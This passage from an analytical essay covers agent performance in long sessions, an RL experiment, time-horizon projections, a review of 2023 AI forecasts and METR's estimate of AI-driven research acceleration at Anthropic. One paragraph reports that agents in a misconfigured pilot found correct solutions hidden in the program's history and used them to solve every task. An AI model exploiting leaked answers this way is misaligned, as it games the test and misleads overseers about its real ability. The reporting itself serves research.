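The results are evidence against the simplest form of Lambert's reply. When the researchers enlarged the context window on SWE-Bench Pro from 200,000 tokens to a million, letting the agent see far more of its own history, every model did worse. Compared with fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 lower and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 lower. The results are also evidence against the idea that a lack of memory is the main problem, since these agents had more memory than they could use well.

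Froger and colleagues then tried to train the missing skill. They started with Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, and had it work through a series of GAIA2-style tasks until its history passed roughly 100,000 tokens. It failed about three-quarters of these tasks, so the history contained plenty of mistakes. They saved that state and ran RL on the next six tasks, with eight attempts from the same starting point. The reward for task $i$ was

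$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15\, \bar r_{\text{later}},$$

where $r_i$ is the score for the task itself and $\bar r_{\text{later}}$ is the average score of the tasks that followed it in the session. An agent that left a misleading file behind would therefore lose some reward. This resembles the proposal for training models to take notes, although here the credit for later tasks added only a small further gain.

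The table shows results on SWE-Bench Pro. None of the training tasks involved programming.

| Training | Fresh session for each task | One continuing session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| RL on single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| RL on single tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| RL on six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
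| RL on six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

The full method raised the score in continuing sessions by 16.4 points, and practice with a long history alone accounts for 15.7 of them. Training on consecutive tasks mainly reduced the agent's output, by 21% to 41% compared with the version that had practised only with a long history. After training, the agent also kept testing its work late in a session, when the original model had almost stopped doing so.

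This result is encouraging for the general claim about post-training. After practising on a simulated phone, the agent coped much better with long programming sessions in a different harness. Its programming in fresh sessions hardly changed, so it seems to have become better at handling its own past work. It trained on only six tasks at a time but kept its advantage through sessions of up to 40. The result is limited to one mid-sized model, and the stronger commercial models had little of this problem to begin with.

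Patel and Byrnes can also point out that, in the same data, no model averaged noticeably higher in a continuing session than in fresh ones, and the trained model still scored 6 points lower. Experience made the agents quicker but not more accurate, whereas a person who has fixed 30 bugs in a program is usually better at fixing the next one. But the researchers used ordinary tasks that an agent can solve in isolation, so there may have been little to gain from experience, and a person's advantage might also have shown up mostly as speed.

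Agents can learn within a session when there is something useful to find. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a badly configured environment left the correct solutions in the program's hidden history. Agents discovered this during the first tasks, and by the third task they were solving everything. In fresh sessions they never used the hidden solutions, because each reset erased what they had learned.

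### Tests on which the four arguments differ

| What is missing | Distinctive prediction | Failed so far | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to cope beyond familiar patterns | Agents fail as work moves away from training data, however good their notes | Breakdown in complex code and unfamiliar games | Months of work that needs a new way of dividing the problem |
| Inherited instincts | Recordings of long work help, up to the length of the recordings | None clearly, though persistence proved easy to train | Recordings of different lengths, with all else equal |
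| Memory and exploration | Notes and harnesses are no substitute for built-in mechanisms | Failure on large software projects, where results are easy to check | Large projects where results are hard to check |
| Learning on the job | An agent with fixed weights stays a newcomer, however long it works | None clearly, though agents do get quicker | Mastering a new field, or months in one workplace |

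A commenter on Ruthenis's post proposes a test of learning. A developer would remove everything about general relativity from a model's training data, give the trained model one textbook on the subject, and then assign it research tasks that a competent graduate student could do. The commenter expects the model to fail at choosing the right way to set up a problem. Byrnes's argument implies the same, while Lambert's suggests that a strong enough model might succeed. Because the test requires training a model from scratch, a developer would most likely use a small open model, and its failure would be weak evidence about the best models.

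Video games are a smaller-scale test of agency. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecast review, Claude Fable took about as long to beat one video game as a typical ten-year-old might. The review gave a 20% chance of a harder achievement in 2026, an AI playing *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player who has had 50 hours of practice. The AI would have the same amount of time to learn and no guides, special training or special harness. An existing project has agents that play the game, but they use a harness built for it, so it is unclear how much the agents learned for themselves.

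Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, complains that researchers measure how smart agents are and not how much they learn. He and his colleagues have built a benchmark around hidden regularities that an agent can discover over many tasks only if it has memory. A company could run a similar comparison on its own work by giving an agent matched tasks in its first and twentieth weeks, and giving the same tasks to a copy that lost its notes every evening. If only the agent with lasting notes improved, and its gains kept pace with a new employee's, fixed weights would be no obstacle to that job. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the employee continued to improve, that would be the first clear evidence for Patel and Byrnes's view.

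## Projecting the trend and checking past forecasts

To project the time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and some reason to think the doubling time will last. If the horizon is now $h$ hours and doubles every $D$ months, the number of months until it reaches $H$ hours is

$$t = D \log_2\frac{H}{h}.$$

### From 27 hours to a working year

Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models of November 2026 at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2. The table gives the number of months from November 2026 to reach each level. Its middle columns start with a doubling time of 3.6 months but make each doubling 10% quicker or slower than the one before.

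| Length of task | Every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% quicker | Each doubling 10% slower | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Three working months (500 hours) | 15 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 17 | 29 | 43 |

If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027 and year-long ones in the autumn of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, the dates would be mid-2028 and mid-2030.

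An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If today's horizon were 13.5 hours instead of 27, every projected date would slip by one doubling time. A doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 would delay the date for tasks that take a working year by 21 months. A gradual bend in the trend hardly affects the date for month-long tasks, because they are only a few doublings away.

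Horizons have doubled more than 15 times since GPT-2, so another six would not be an extreme extension of the trend. The recent pace has a much shorter history. To choose between curves, Epoch AI fitted several to past data and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its general capabilities index and October 2024 on METR's horizons, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to focus on RL. Projecting a 3.6-month doubling time forward therefore assumes that those changes will keep producing gains at that rate, or that something else will replace them.

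### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A model with a 167-hour horizon would still fail at half of all month-long tasks. If a program can check the results, the user can rerun the agent after a failure, although that won't help on tasks the agent always fails. Without such a program, a person has to check the finished work to find the half that is wrong.

Models take longer to reach higher success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks two doublings after they reached 50%. At the faster rate, that would be about 17 months from November 2026. Under Ord's half-life approximation, 99% success would take about two and a half years.

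The horizon also measures tasks by how long they take newcomers. If maintainers remained 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors on longer tasks, a maintainer would finish a newcomer's working month of tasks in 9 to 33 hours. Reaching tasks that take a maintainer a month would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would add 8 to 15 months even at the faster rate. The projections also leave out work that involves colleagues, changing instructions or disputed results.

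### The 2023 forecasts

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Nobody can check those estimates yet, but the three also made claims about the years before those dates.

Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario, and each forecaster estimated how likely AGI (human-level general AI) would be by 2027 if events reached each stage on schedule.

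| Stage | Scheduled for | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | – | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A bigger model that can operate a computer | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Developers train it as a general assistant agent | Mid-2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model again, with a better harness | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions use it like a coworker, and AI researchers say it doubles their productivity | Mid-2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
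| 5. It does nearly all the research at its developer | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence | Mid-2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo's scenario was more accurate about the order of events than about their dates, and superintelligence did not arrive by the date it gave. He had offered the scenario as a thought experiment, with a timeline slightly faster than his median of 2027, and later judged that events had followed its early stages a few months late.

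Erdil's median scenario was less accurate. He expected AI systems to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, but they reached that standard in less than two. He also expected single AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. A commenter noted in early 2025 that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and that tripling each year would take it past $30 billion in 2026. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which is consistent with that estimate.

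In the dialogue, Erdil and Kokotajlo argued about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Erdil would have stretched any forecast by some multiple. Kokotajlo replied that such delays affect forecasts built from a list of steps, and that nobody would halve the slope of a steady trend line to allow for them. Kokotajlo's reasoning did well on this point, since his own list of steps slipped by months while the time-horizon trend grew steeper.

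Another of Cotra's good forecasts was that models probably wouldn't soon transfer skills as people do, but could still speed up AI research if developers trained them directly for it. The weak transfer in most of the experiments on small models and the rapid progress on AI research tasks both fit that view. Erdil was right to expect odd gaps in ability to persist, but gave them too much weight when forecasting how well agents would do research. He thought that in ten years agents might still lack good intuitions about which research directions were promising, but *TasteVal* suggests that they can already choose experiments more efficiently than experts on some tasks.

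In the later comments, Cotra wrote that agents had progressed on tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had also overestimated how useful they would be outside programming, and still had no agent she would trust to book a flight. Erdil shortened his median from 40 years to 30, but thought agency and coherence over long contexts had stayed roughly on trend. His view was reasonable in early 2025, when the longest horizon was about 40 minutes, but he underestimated how much the pace would soon matter.

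Kokotajlo moved his forecast later for a time. His median for superintelligence went from 2027 to 2029, according to podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, partly because METR found that AI slowed down experienced programmers. Newer models appear to speed them up, so this reason for a later forecast has weakened.

### Forecasts of the horizon itself

The longest measured horizon grew about sixfold in the ten months from o3 in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though no record-setting model did much more than double the previous record. This pattern fits an observation Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made in August 2025, that large increases in RL had brought no very large jump in ability. But given the total growth, the absence of a large jump was poor evidence of slow progress.

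On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours, applied the long-run trend, and added a little because growth might have sped up. By March she considered her forecast far too low. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and it had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

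The measured 27 hours can't confirm the January forecast, despite appearing to, because it comes from METR's new, harder tasks, and Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like the old ones. If February's 12-hour horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on the old tasks would be about 96 hours by the end of December. METR's old suite can't measure a horizon that long, so neither forecast can be scored properly. The March reasoning still looks better, because it gave more weight to the recent pace. Even in January, extrapolating from five hours at the 2024–2025 rate on METR's original tasks would have given about 65 hours, compared with 21 at the long-run rate.

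*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Its argument was much like Ord's, that companies could scale up RL easily only until it took a sizable share of their compute. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown so far, although 2027 could still prove the post right. The premise about RL was sound, but the assumption that no other source of progress would compensate for slower RL scaling was weak.

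Commenters on the post thought the 80% horizons already showed a slowdown. METR later found that its curve fitting had generally understated those horizons, which weakens the evidence for a slowdown.

The post also estimated that models would need horizons of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this happened when the best public models still had horizons of about a day.

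### What could slow the trend

RL compute can't keep growing faster than total compute once it makes up most of the budget, but the money available to increase total compute is still growing. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* projects that funding will become a tighter constraint after 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

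Very long tasks also take a lot of compute to train on. Suppose a developer runs 16 attempts at each of 1,000 month-long tasks, and each attempt uses a million tokens for every hour the task would take a human, in line with Ord's guess for hour-long tasks. One pass through the tasks would take 2.7 trillion tokens and yield at most 16,000 bits of pass-or-fail information. Year-long tasks would need 12 times as many tokens for the same number of bits. Milestones and saved intermediate states would reduce the compute needed, but someone has to design them.

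Measuring progress would also become harder. Having two people attempt each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, and doing the same with year-long tasks would take 100 working years. A slowdown or an acceleration could go unnoticed for some time.

Slow feedback may set a firmer limit, because spending more doesn't let anyone find out early whether a research direction was worth three years of work. Agents could keep doubling their time horizons on software tasks while hardly improving at this kind of work. The trend would then be accurate but cover a shrinking share of what people want done.

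A single strong model can also make growth look faster than it is. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview jumped ahead because Anthropic trained it with more compute than the company's earlier trend implied. If so, progress would slow again with later models. But the post's rough estimate of that compute was close to the industry's longer trend.

### What could speed it up

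The horizon would grow faster than exponentially if each doubling required less new skill than the last, as Kokotajlo expects for very long tasks. Cotra's March post suggests this might happen because longer tasks are easier to divide. Two people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A day-long task is also hard to divide, but a month-long project often goes better with a written design and separate pieces, and people nearly always divide work that takes years. Many long software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

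If that were entirely true, agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would replace a shared memory of the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without understanding the rest might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do.

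Early results are encouraging on tasks with very precise specifications. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person working alone many weeks or months. Cotra judged that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on this kind of work. Replacing the billing system is a harder test because much of the specification would emerge during the work.

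### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

AI could also steepen the trend by speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR, which took no payment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

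METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
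| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On those figures, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

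Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public index scores support some acceleration, but the estimate of how much AI contributed depends largely on METR's judgement.

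The result still surprised some well-informed forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

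Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from more training compute and from methods that use it better. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and in Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the range at four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

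Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company is weak support for such a large extrapolation. In the same model, AI must also multiply researchers' labour by more and more just to hold the new pace, because ideas get harder to find. The 3.6-month doubling time probably already includes much of AI's help, so adding METR's twofold speedup on top would count that help twice. Progress will accelerate further only if AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. METR saw no obvious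 bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.
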